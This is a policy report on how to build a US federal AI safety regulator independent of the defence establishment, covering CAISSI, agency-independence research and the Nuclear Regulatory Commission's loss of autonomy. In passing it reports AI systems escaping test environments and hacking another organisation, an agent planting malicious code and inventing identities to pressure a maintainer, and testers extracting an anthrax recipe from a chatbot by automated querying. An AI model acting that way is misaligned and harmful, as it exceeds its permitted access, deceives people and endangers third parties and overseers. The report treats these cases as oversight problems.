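# Designing a federal AI safety regulator independent of the defence establishment

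## Who oversees advanced AI in the United States now

No federal statute creates a regulator for the safety of advanced artificial intelligence in the United States. As of December 2026, the government tests the most capable AI models only if the companies that build them agree, mostly through CAISSI, a Commerce Department unit with about 30 staff. The Treasury, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several White House offices divide the rest of the work. A civilian regulator could be created and called the Federal AI Safety Authority (the Authority). Its founding law would keep it outside the control of the defence establishment, meaning the Pentagon, the military commands, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other intelligence agencies, and the White House security staff who direct them.

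### What the tests look for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Today's frontier models are the newest systems from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They write software, answer scientific questions and work as "agents" that carry out long tasks with little human prompting. Because the most capable models change over time, drafters of bills usually define the term by something they can measure, such as the computing power used to train the model, its capabilities or the size of its developer.

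A frontier model learns its abilities from huge quantities of training data, so its developer has to find out afterwards what it can do. Pre-deployment evaluation is the search for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the developer releases the model or anyone uses it. Evaluators want to know what the model could do without safeguards. For that purpose, developers often give them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISSI (then called CAISI). Evaluators also want to know how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards that ordinary users will meet.

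A test of safeguards can be fairly crude. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described four specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused at first, but after they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of questions, it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

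A recipe is still some way from a weapon, and what officials would really like to measure is "uplift", the difference a model makes to what a person could manage without it. The method is unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) presents a first public draft of guidance, open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

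A safety regulator would deal with cyberattacks as well as biological weapons. Cyberattacks were the most visible danger of 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP.

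Loss of control is a different kind of harm, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, in ways they did not intend and may not be able to stop. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had got out of a test environment and hacked another organisation. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* identified the victim as Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents, Gold wrote for CNN in August in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The stage at which a regulator's powers begin matters a good deal, because the OpenAI system escaped during testing and a regulator that saw models only at release would have been too late.

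### Statutes, orders and agencies

A statute is a law that Congress passes with the President's signature or over a veto. It can bind private companies, and it lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to executive branch officials. It needs no vote, but it can only use powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives, and the next President can cancel it. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

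President Trump's order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, shows how little an executive order can require of a company. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but they break no law if they decline. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Under its standard closing clauses, agencies must carry it out within existing law and with whatever money Congress has provided, and nobody can enforce it in court.

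Most federal bodies belong to a department, such as Commerce or Defense, led by a secretary whom the President appoints and can dismiss. (The Department of Defense has also used the title Department of War since September 2025.) An independent agency is outside the departments. Constitutional lawyers use the term more strictly, for a body, usually a commission, whose heads have removal protection. This means that, by statute, the President may dismiss them only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. How far Congress may still grant that protection depends on Supreme Court rulings of June 2026.

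People in Washington use the word "independent" much more loosely, applying it even to bodies whose heads the administration can dismiss at will. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* counts the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which is part of the White House, among "several independent science agencies". The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, called CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department".

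The President nominates senior officials and the Senate confirms them, but senators have very little say over their removal. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives a recent example. Senators questioned Sean Cairncross's lack of cybersecurity experience before confirming him as National Cyber Director, and the White House replaced him in November 2026. Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, for the post.

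Congress also controls agencies' funding through appropriations, the laws, normally passed each year, that permit agencies to spend money. When Congress is late, it passes a stopgap. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) explains that the current one keeps agencies at fiscal 2026 levels through 11 December. Being outside a department does not exempt an agency from this process, since the Senate committee's bill for Commerce also funds NASA and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

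The President holds two easily confused roles. As head of the executive branch, the President oversees the civilian officials who carry out the laws Congress writes. As commander in chief, the President gives orders to the armed forces through a chain of command that includes the Secretary of Defense. In this report, a "command" is any military or executive body that can order AI systems into use and answers to the President.

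Trump issued two directives in the first week of June 2026 that show both roles. Executive Order 14409 dealt mainly with cyber defence and with how the government would examine companies' models. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued three days later, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

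### CAISSI

The existing body closest to the Authority is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute at the British AI safety summit in November 2023, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* recalls. The present name came into use in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes. The unit's work changed less. Two people familiar with it told Transformer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency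 we need*, that it was still testing frontier models, as it had since its creation.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the AI industry's main point of contact in government and puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations. Its stated focus is "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples don't include loss of control, although NIST has also published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models. CAISSI is also meant to help guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a promotional job that fits poorly with the work of a safety body.

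Testing of American models relies on voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST said the unit had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and allow it in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part.

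The developer decides what to do after a test. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISSI. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. CAISSI can run tests and write voluntary guidelines, but it cannot set binding standards.

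CAISI also does not fully control what it publishes. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, another Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says administration officials told it in June to stop issuing its assessments of models. The halt does not seem to have been total, because CAISI's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

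CAISSI has no statute of its own either. An executive decision created it, so a later one could close it. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish it by statute, but the bill has not become law. The unit also lacks a permanent director. The White House removed one after four days in April, his successor resigned about three months later, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has filled in since August, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* reported.

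Press accounts put CAISSI's budget at either $10 million or about $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. CAISSI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool for upgrading agencies' technology, and Transformer reaches $15 million by spreading that loan over two years. The larger figure may not last, because the fund's record, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, shows that $6.2 million of the loan is already committed.

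CAISSI's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That is roughly $88 million, almost six times the higher estimate for CAISSI and nearly nine times the lower one. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million. Gold puts CAISSI's staff at roughly 30 and the British institute's at three times that, but the British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone.

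Neither CAISSI nor the British institute has direct regulatory powers, so comparing them gives some idea of what money and staff can do without legal force. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their leading models of mid-2026 listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered but none that CAISSI had. CAISSI may have reported flaws that the companies kept private.

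### The other federal bodies

Every body below answers to the President, either directly or through a department head.

- The NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides under Executive Order 14409 which models count as "covered frontier models", on the basis of classified tests of their cyber capabilities. One general heads both it and US Cyber Command, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* notes.
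- The Pentagon uses AI on a large scale, has its own Super Intelligence Office, and helps to design the voluntary framework through the NSA.
- The National Cyber Director, a White House official, coordinates cybersecurity policy; Cairncross led the work of putting the June order into effect.
- The Treasury shares the design of the voluntary framework and leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.
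- The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies and since October has coordinated federal AI policy, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and has a share in the voluntary framework.
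- The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the President, and agencies consult its director on frontier models.
- The Justice Department prosecutes crimes that people commit with AI, and now coordinates those cases through a task force that Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes.
- The Commerce Department, apart from CAISSI, controls exports of sensitive technology.

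Export control has had more effect than anything in the voluntary framework. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, until the two sides settled their dispute. CAISSI had reportedly tested the model days earlier, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer.

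## What formal independence consists of

Every federal body that now works on AI safety answers to the President. Congress could design the Authority differently, because it has written various protections into agencies' founding laws for more than a century. Formal independence is the sum of the legal protections that shield a body from outside direction. Actual independence is how far the body makes decisions without that direction in practice.

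Lawyers have usually classified federal agencies as either "executive" or "independent". Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, tested this division by checking the founding statutes of 81 agencies for seven protections. Only 23 agencies had removal protection. No protection appeared in every agency commonly called independent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, has no removal clause at all. Datla and Revesz concluded that agencies lie on a spectrum, and that a President acting within the Constitution may do to any of them whatever no statute forbids. If they are right, calling the Authority "independent" in its founding law would achieve very little, and Congress would have to spell out each protection it wanted.

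### Who runs the body

Commissioners need Senate confirmation, as department heads do. Congress can narrow the President's choice by requiring particular qualifications, or by letting the members of a commission elect their own chair. Chairs usually manage the staff and set the agenda, and the President can demote most chairs at will, though not remove them from the commission. A President who can pick and demote the chair therefore has considerable influence even over a well-protected commission.

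An official with a fixed term must be confirmed by the Senate again to serve another. President Obama kept Robert Gates, his predecessor's defence secretary, without a Senate vote because the post has no term. By contrast, Ben Bernanke had to win a contested Senate vote in 2010 to serve a second term as chair of the Federal Reserve. Congress normally staggers commissioners' terms to end in different years, so a new President has to work with earlier Presidents' appointees until seats open.

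A fixed term does not by itself prevent dismissal. The FBI director has a ten-year term but no removal protection, which requires a separate clause. That clause usually allows dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", grounds the Supreme Court had not defined when Datla and Revesz wrote. It works mainly as a deterrent, because the President has to state a cause and the official can contest it in court. It has deterred much less since June 2026, when the Court ruled that Presidents may dismiss the heads of multimember agencies without cause (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). A milder protection is to require the President to explain a dismissal to Congress. Datla and Revesz partly credit such a rule for the success of a Comptroller of the Currency, who was then a Treasury employee, in ignoring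 a presidential directive.

Party-balance rules cap how many members may belong to one party, and they seem to affect decisions. Datla and Revesz describe a study of nine agencies in which Daniel Ho found that members' party predicted their votes even after he controlled for the appointing President. But seats for the party opposing the President tend to stay empty longer, because the President has little reason to fill them quickly.

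Empty seats matter because of quorum rules, which set how many members must take part before a commission can decide anything. A quorum stops one or two members from acting in the name of all, but it also lets a President or a hostile Senate stop a commission from acting by leaving seats empty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, according to TMIA's *Trump's NRC firing raises alarms at pro-nuclear and watchdog groups alike*. In an agency with a single head, one vacancy can have the same effect. In 2011 senators blocked Obama's nominee to lead the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which could not act without a director.

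### Money, rules, lawsuits and staff

Agencies funded by yearly appropriations send their budget requests first to the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office, which can cut them before Congress sees them. Congress can instead fund an agency through fees or other income, as it did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It can also have the agency send its request to Congress and the budget office at the same time, as it first did for the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, so that committees can see what the White House cut. But agencies that are independent of the President may get less money. Kenneth Meier, whom Datla and Revesz cite, found that between 1970 and 1976 the budgets of independent regulators grew by 5% on average and those of other regulators by 12%.

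The budget office also clears agencies' testimony and legislative proposals. Agencies with a statutory exemption can report directly to Congress, even when the White House would rather they didn't. Justice Department lawyers have read some of these exemptions narrowly, arguing that a duty to report to Congress and the President at the same time covers only recommendations that superiors in the executive branch have already approved.

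White House review of rules goes back to President Reagan. *The President's Constitutional Power to Order Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Gray, 2017) explains that since then executive agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of their proposed rules and issue only those whose benefits exceed the costs. President Trump extended that review to independent agencies by executive order in 2025. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, thought the order might improve rules, since independent agencies have often lagged in economic analysis. But a reviewer who can send a rule back can also stall it. Datla and Revesz argued in The Regulatory Review that only a statute can exempt an agency from review.

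Control over lawsuits gets less attention but could matter more for the Authority. Unless Congress provides otherwise, Justice Department lawyers represent every federal agency in court, and they can refuse to bring a case, decline to appeal or argue a different reading of the agency's own statute. Margaret Lemos, whose study Datla and Revesz discuss, found some conflict between agency and government lawyers in about 27% of the Supreme Court cases that turned on an agency's reading of a statute. The Justice Department also maintains that courts usually cannot hear one agency's suit against another, and it blocks agencies that try to enforce their statutes that way. Without its own lawyers, the Authority would have little chance of suing the Pentagon.

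Presidents care about whether an agency can litigate on its own. In his last months in office, George H. W. Bush threatened to remove the governors of the Postal Service because they claimed that right. A district court issued an injunction against him, and an appeals court later upheld the governors' claim.

The most mundane of these protections is control of hiring, which lets an agency keep recruiting while the President freezes hiring elsewhere. An AI safety regulator would have to compete with AI companies for people who can test frontier models, so a freeze of even a year could do it a lot of damage.

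### Independent of whom

An agency's independence may mean freedom from the President, the defence establishment, the industry it regulates or party politics. *Designing Agency Independence* (Metzger, 2011) points out that the right structure depends on which of these the designer has in mind.

A body can have one element of independence without the others. Governors of the Federal Reserve have removal protection but no party-balance rule. The Federal Election Commission has a party-balance rule, but its statute has no clause restricting the removal of members. The Interstate Commerce Commission, an early model for independent agencies, had legal protection from the President, but critics still held that the railroads it regulated had captured it, meaning that it had come to serve their interests.

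Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argued that legal scholars had concentrated on presidential control and neglected capture, although fear of capture is often the reason for insulating an agency. She identified five features that help an agency withstand one-sided pressure from interest groups, including its source of funding, the qualifications it requires of appointees and its duties to consult other bodies. Some protections would conflict for the Authority, since fees from AI companies would free it from yearly appropriations but make it depend on a handful of very rich firms.

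Independence from the defence establishment is hard to separate from independence from the President, who is also commander in chief. CAISSI is outside the military chain of command, yet its staff began reporting to the White House in 2026. A civilian commission can also come to rely on military information. In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactor licences reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports critics' worry that secrecy restrictions on the data could bypass civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. An AI regulator could be in the same position if the most revealing tests of a model were classified.

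### Measuring it

Selin (2015), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, collected data on 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies. Counting clauses is a crude way to compare agencies, so she used a latent variable model, a statistical method that infers a hidden quantity, here independence, from how visible features occur together. The agencies varied along two dimensions: limits on whom politicians can appoint to the key posts, and limits on politicians' power to review an agency's decisions. An agency can score high on one and low on the other.

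In Europe, the standard tool for measuring formal independence has been Fabrizio Gilardi's index, which uses statutes to answer questions such as how long the agency head's term is, whether the government can dismiss the head and who controls the budget. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) used it to compare regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. He examined two reasons governments might give up control: to make their promises credible to investors and others, and to constrain the rivals who may replace them.

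Neither measure shows whether politicians keep their hands off. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, looked for an answer in the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 West European countries. For each regulator they calculated how fast its chiefs turned over, and how often a change of government led to a new chief within six months. They rescaled both figures to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If T is turnover and V is vulnerability to a change of government, their score for actual independence is

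A = 1 − (T + V) / 2

so that regulators whose chiefs came and went with governments scored low. For formal independence they used Gilardi's data but reweighted his questions, whose original weights they considered arbitrary.

Formal independence predicted actual independence after controlling for the strength of the rule of law and the number of parties whose consent a government needs, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence was associated with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence, which has a standard deviation of 0.82. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice the effect. On these estimates, the Greek financial regulator could match the actual independence of its German counterpart only if Greece became as law-abiding as Norway and gave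 the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

The result is somewhat fragile. Without those controls, the correlation between formal and actual independence is only 0.03, and the effect weakens when the window after a change of government is nine or twelve months instead of six. Turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a chief who stays in office for a long time may be either independent or obedient. Hanretty and Koop found little sign of obedience among the longest-serving chiefs, but they had to assume that low turnover generally means independence.

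Some evidence suggests that the statutes are worth having anyway. In *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, Hanretty and Koop (2017) compared competition authorities in 30 countries and found that those with more formal independence did better work. None of these studies isolates the effect of a single clause in an American law.

### Three bodies compared

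The table compares CAISSI with the NRC and the Federal Reserve. Most entries for the latter two come from Datla and Revesz, so they describe the statutes as of 2013. CAISSI's entries mostly follow from its place in the Commerce Department.

| Protection | NRC | Federal Reserve | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Five commissioners | Seven governors | One director |
| Appointment | President and Senate | President and Senate | Administration alone |
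| Terms | Five years, staggered | Fourteen years, staggered | None |
| Chair | President's choice | Four-year term, with Senate consent | No chair |
| Removal protection in statute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Party balance | Yes | No | No |
| Funding | Yearly appropriations | Own earnings | Yearly appropriations and a loan |
| Exemption from White House clearance of testimony | No | Yes | No |
| Own lawyers in court | No | Yes, fully or in part | No |

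The NRC resembles the Federal Reserve in the rows about its members, but it is much more like CAISSI in the rows about money, testimony and lawsuits. Anyone who judged the NRC by removal protection alone would have thought it far safer than it was.

A table of this kind also leaves out who would enforce removal protection. In practice, the dismissed official has to find the money and the will to sue, and commissioners have generally left without contesting their removal. The table also doesn't show whether a body has enough skilled people to reach its own conclusions. Caughey and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to form one's own goals together with the capacity to act on them. A commission can lose that capacity without any change in its statute.

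### The NRC since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an order to reform the NRC, which he blamed for holding back nuclear power. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), says the commission had 18 months to overhaul its rules and had to set fixed deadlines for licences. The order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, directed the NRC to reorganise and cut staff in consultation with its team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk had led.

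Three weeks later the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, in an email that gave no cause. His term ran until 2029, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). A spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reported that no President had fired an NRC commissioner before.

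Hanson was removed from office despite having a fixed term, a removal clause and a seat on a commission with a party-balance rule. The quorum rule did not protect him either, since the NRC still had enough members to vote and announced that it would carry on.

Rao (2014) argued in *Removal* that the power to dismiss is both necessary and sufficient for presidential control. The NRC case only partly fits that view, because the order came before the dismissal. Datla and Revesz's theory explains the order rather well. No statute clearly forbade a President to set the commission's agenda, so Trump set it. The dismissal probably made the remaining commissioners less inclined to resist, but the two events came too close together for anyone to measure their effects separately.

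Large changes followed. In March 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reported an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%. In July the NRC proposed to drop its principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on dose limits instead. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would make the rules clearer without lowering safety standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, told Reuters that it would expose workers and the public to more radiation (*US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, The Daily Record, 2026). In November the NRC narrowed the work of its outside committee of reactor safety experts to what the law requires. It presented the new rule as a response to Trump's order (*NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*,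 The Vanguard USA, 2026).

The commission also shrank, from 2,957 staff in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). That piece defends the changes, pointing out that the NRC dismissed only four people, that nine in ten departures were resignations or retirements, and that the commission approved a new type of small reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Most of the officials and outsiders the auditors interviewed were not worried about safety. But hiring had stalled under a government-wide freeze, from which the NRC had no protection.

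The auditors' interviews concern competence and speed, and a regulator can have both while following instructions. The clearest evidence on independence comes from inside government. Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had joined through DOGE, told Energy Department officials in the summer of 2025 to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. That was one official's boast, but it gets some support from the way the NRC regularly presents new rules as carrying out the President's order. Nieh rejects the criticism, and in June 2026 he defended the agency's autonomy with the phrase that became the headline of Acharya (2026), *'Independence does not mean isolation'*.

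The commission can still raise some concerns publicly. In May 2026, almost a year after Hanson's dismissal, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* quotes him calling the situation "unsustainable". The White House was then asking Congress to cut the commission's funding by another 8.1%.

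## Arguments for and against keeping safety regulation out of defence hands

The White House gained its hold over the NRC without help from the armed forces, so keeping the Authority away from the defence establishment in particular needs a separate justification. The usual case rests on four premises. The defence establishment buys and uses frontier models, so it would be judging its own tools. Its secrecy prevents outsiders from checking its verdicts. Developers and foreign governments cooperate less readily with a security agency. Finally, whoever controls both the most capable AI and the review of its safety faces few other checks.

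Critics of separation reply that defence already has the experts and classified information needed for good testing, that a second body would slow the country down in a race with China, and that an unelected regulator could weaken elected officials' control of the military. Defence experts could take part in testing under either arrangement. The disagreement is over who decides whether a model is safe enough and who gets to see the evidence.

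### Judging one's own tools

The defence establishment uses frontier models. The NSA is an intended user, and it also decides which models are covered by Executive Order 14409, signed in June. It is harder to establish whether using the models makes an agency more lenient in judging them.

One reason to expect leniency is that people who decide what to do about a risk may let their preferences bias their estimates of it. The National Research Council gave this warning in a 1983 report on federal risk assessment, which distinguished risk assessment (estimating how likely and how bad a harm is) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). The Council stopped short of recommending separate staff because it feared that the two groups would stop talking to each other. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies the distinction to an imagined government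 project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. It does recommend a separate team, because the stakes are enormous and geopolitics could distort the estimates, and suggests weekly meetings to keep the two groups sharing information.

Military organisations may also count harm differently. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished two scales for measuring harm. The first puts the welfare of the whole first. The second gives more weight to each further day the same person suffers, so one person disabled for a year counts as worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. Starr thought that democracies mix the two, while autocracies and military organisations rely heavily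 on the first. This is an engineer's observation about institutions, and it doesn't show how the Pentagon's evaluators behave.

There is a decent case that military buyers test hard, because their own people get hurt when equipment fails. The Pentagon also has a formal standard, MIL-STD-882, for removing hazards and deciding how much of the remaining risk to accept. Hastings-Woodhouse would consider people from defence testing organisations for the project's oversight board. Khlaaf and Myers West fault AI companies and AI safety groups for replacing the military's safety tradition with looser ideas, and they want military AI to meet the old thresholds. Their paper is therefore a better argument for denying control of safety standards to people in a hurry to adopt AI, wherever they work, than for denying it to the Pentagon.

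But a buyer such as the military mostly cares about failures that hurt the buyer. Cyber Command would want a model that is very good at breaking into computers, even though the model would endanger any hospital whose software it can attack, so the same test result could please Cyber Command and alarm a regulator. The direct way to find out whether defence evaluators are lenient would be to give them and a group of outsiders the same model and compare their verdicts, which would require someone to publish both.

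### Secrecy and outside checking

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the threshold that brings a model under the June order is classified. It says decisions about who may use frontier models are quietly shifting out of open politics. Outsiders who don't know the threshold can hardly argue that it is too high.

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of its work. Its Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of testing in areas such as cyber, chemistry and biology, according to the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In October 2026 the institute published a study of one safeguard: removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models that anyone can download. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it. Developers and rival laboratories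 can repeat a published study like this and point out any errors.

Other countries use the British results. In its May assessment of Anthropic's Mythos, the French cybersecurity hub Campus Cyber (2026) relied on the British institute's finding that the model was much better at discovering and exploiting software flaws. It still called the improvement only probable until independent European experts had checked it.

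The institute has also published its own mistakes. In July 2026 one of the AI agents it was testing tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. Staff found and disclosed the problem, which let other testers learn from it. A classified programme could have had the same accident without anyone outside hearing of it.

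Civilian bodies keep secrets too, though. When a minister was asked in Parliament which companies had given the institute their latest models before release, the reply was that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). CAISI was part of a civilian department in June 2026 when administration officials told it to stop issuing its assessments. Keeping the Authority outside defence would therefore not be enough to protect its right to publish, and the statute would have to protect that right explicitly.

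Some findings ought to stay secret. A full account of how testers got an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot would help others do the same. It is sensible to classify those particular findings rather than the whole body of work. A regulator can report that a safeguard failed, and how long that took, while withholding the method. Wählisch suggests aggregated figures and anonymised case studies for the same purpose. Secrecy does not rule out independent testers either. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* sets out how outsiders could evaluate models securely, and its first recommendation is not to let security concerns get in the way of safety-critical work.

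### What the defence establishment knows

The best practical objection to separation is that a civilian regulator would start out without intelligence on what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do, staff with security clearances, or computers secure enough to hold a list of exploitable software flaws. The defence establishment has most of these resources.

Mythos made this objection much stronger. Anthropic had found thousands of flaws in other organisations' software before it gave the model to a handful of them in April, according to AFP in Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. *Le modèle d'IA « Mythos » d'Anthropic a découvert des failles* reports that an American official then told the Associated Press that, in a test, the model had found vulnerabilities in some of the government's most sensitive computer systems within hours. The results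 of such a test amount to a set of ways into those systems, so it is hard to argue that a model like this becomes a security matter only when someone misuses it.

Developers also need protection from spies. RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, grades AI companies' security from level 1 to level 5. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) noted that no company then met level 3, which would probably stop criminal syndicates. Belfield expected companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top levels, which are meant to withstand attacks by states. Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians in charge of safety decisions but suggests that the NSA carry emergency warnings from an AGI project to the President, because the agency already knows how to run a classified alert system.

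The Authority could rely on the NSA for threat intelligence and a secure building, and still run its own tests there and reach its own verdict. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow testing in classified settings. But a regulator that learns about threats only from the NSA will find it hard to disagree with the NSA about them, so the Authority would need enough cleared staff of its own to read the raw intelligence.

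Defence expertise is also more useful for some of the dangers a regulator has to cover than for others. Intelligence about enemies is essential for judging a model's use in cyberattacks or biological weapons, but much less useful for judging loss of control, where the trouble starts with the system and the people running it. No enemy was involved when an OpenAI system escaped its test environment or when the British institute's agent acted in unintended ways. Those cases require people who understand how models behave and how to contain them, and the July accident suggests that a civilian tester could use help with containment.

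Funding can change where people with the necessary skills work. Britain had no AI safety institute before 2023, and it built its present team of testers outside the defence ministry. Secure computers and security clearances take longer to acquire, and an Authority without them would have to depend on other agencies for years.

### Where other countries put their institutes

Britain's AI institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would work more closely with the defence ministry's research laboratory, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In the department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the minister promised that the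 institute's work would not change.

In France, by contrast, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, an office under the Prime Minister, leads the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) alongside the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, according to indiplomacy. INESIA dates from January 2025 and is a partnership of four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government centre for digital regulation (LNE, 2025). The secretariat counts INESIA's plans among its own achievements, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale's defence committee. One of INESIA's eleven projects for 2026 and 2027 calls on the defence ministry's AI agency for help in evaluating cybersecurity, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA*.

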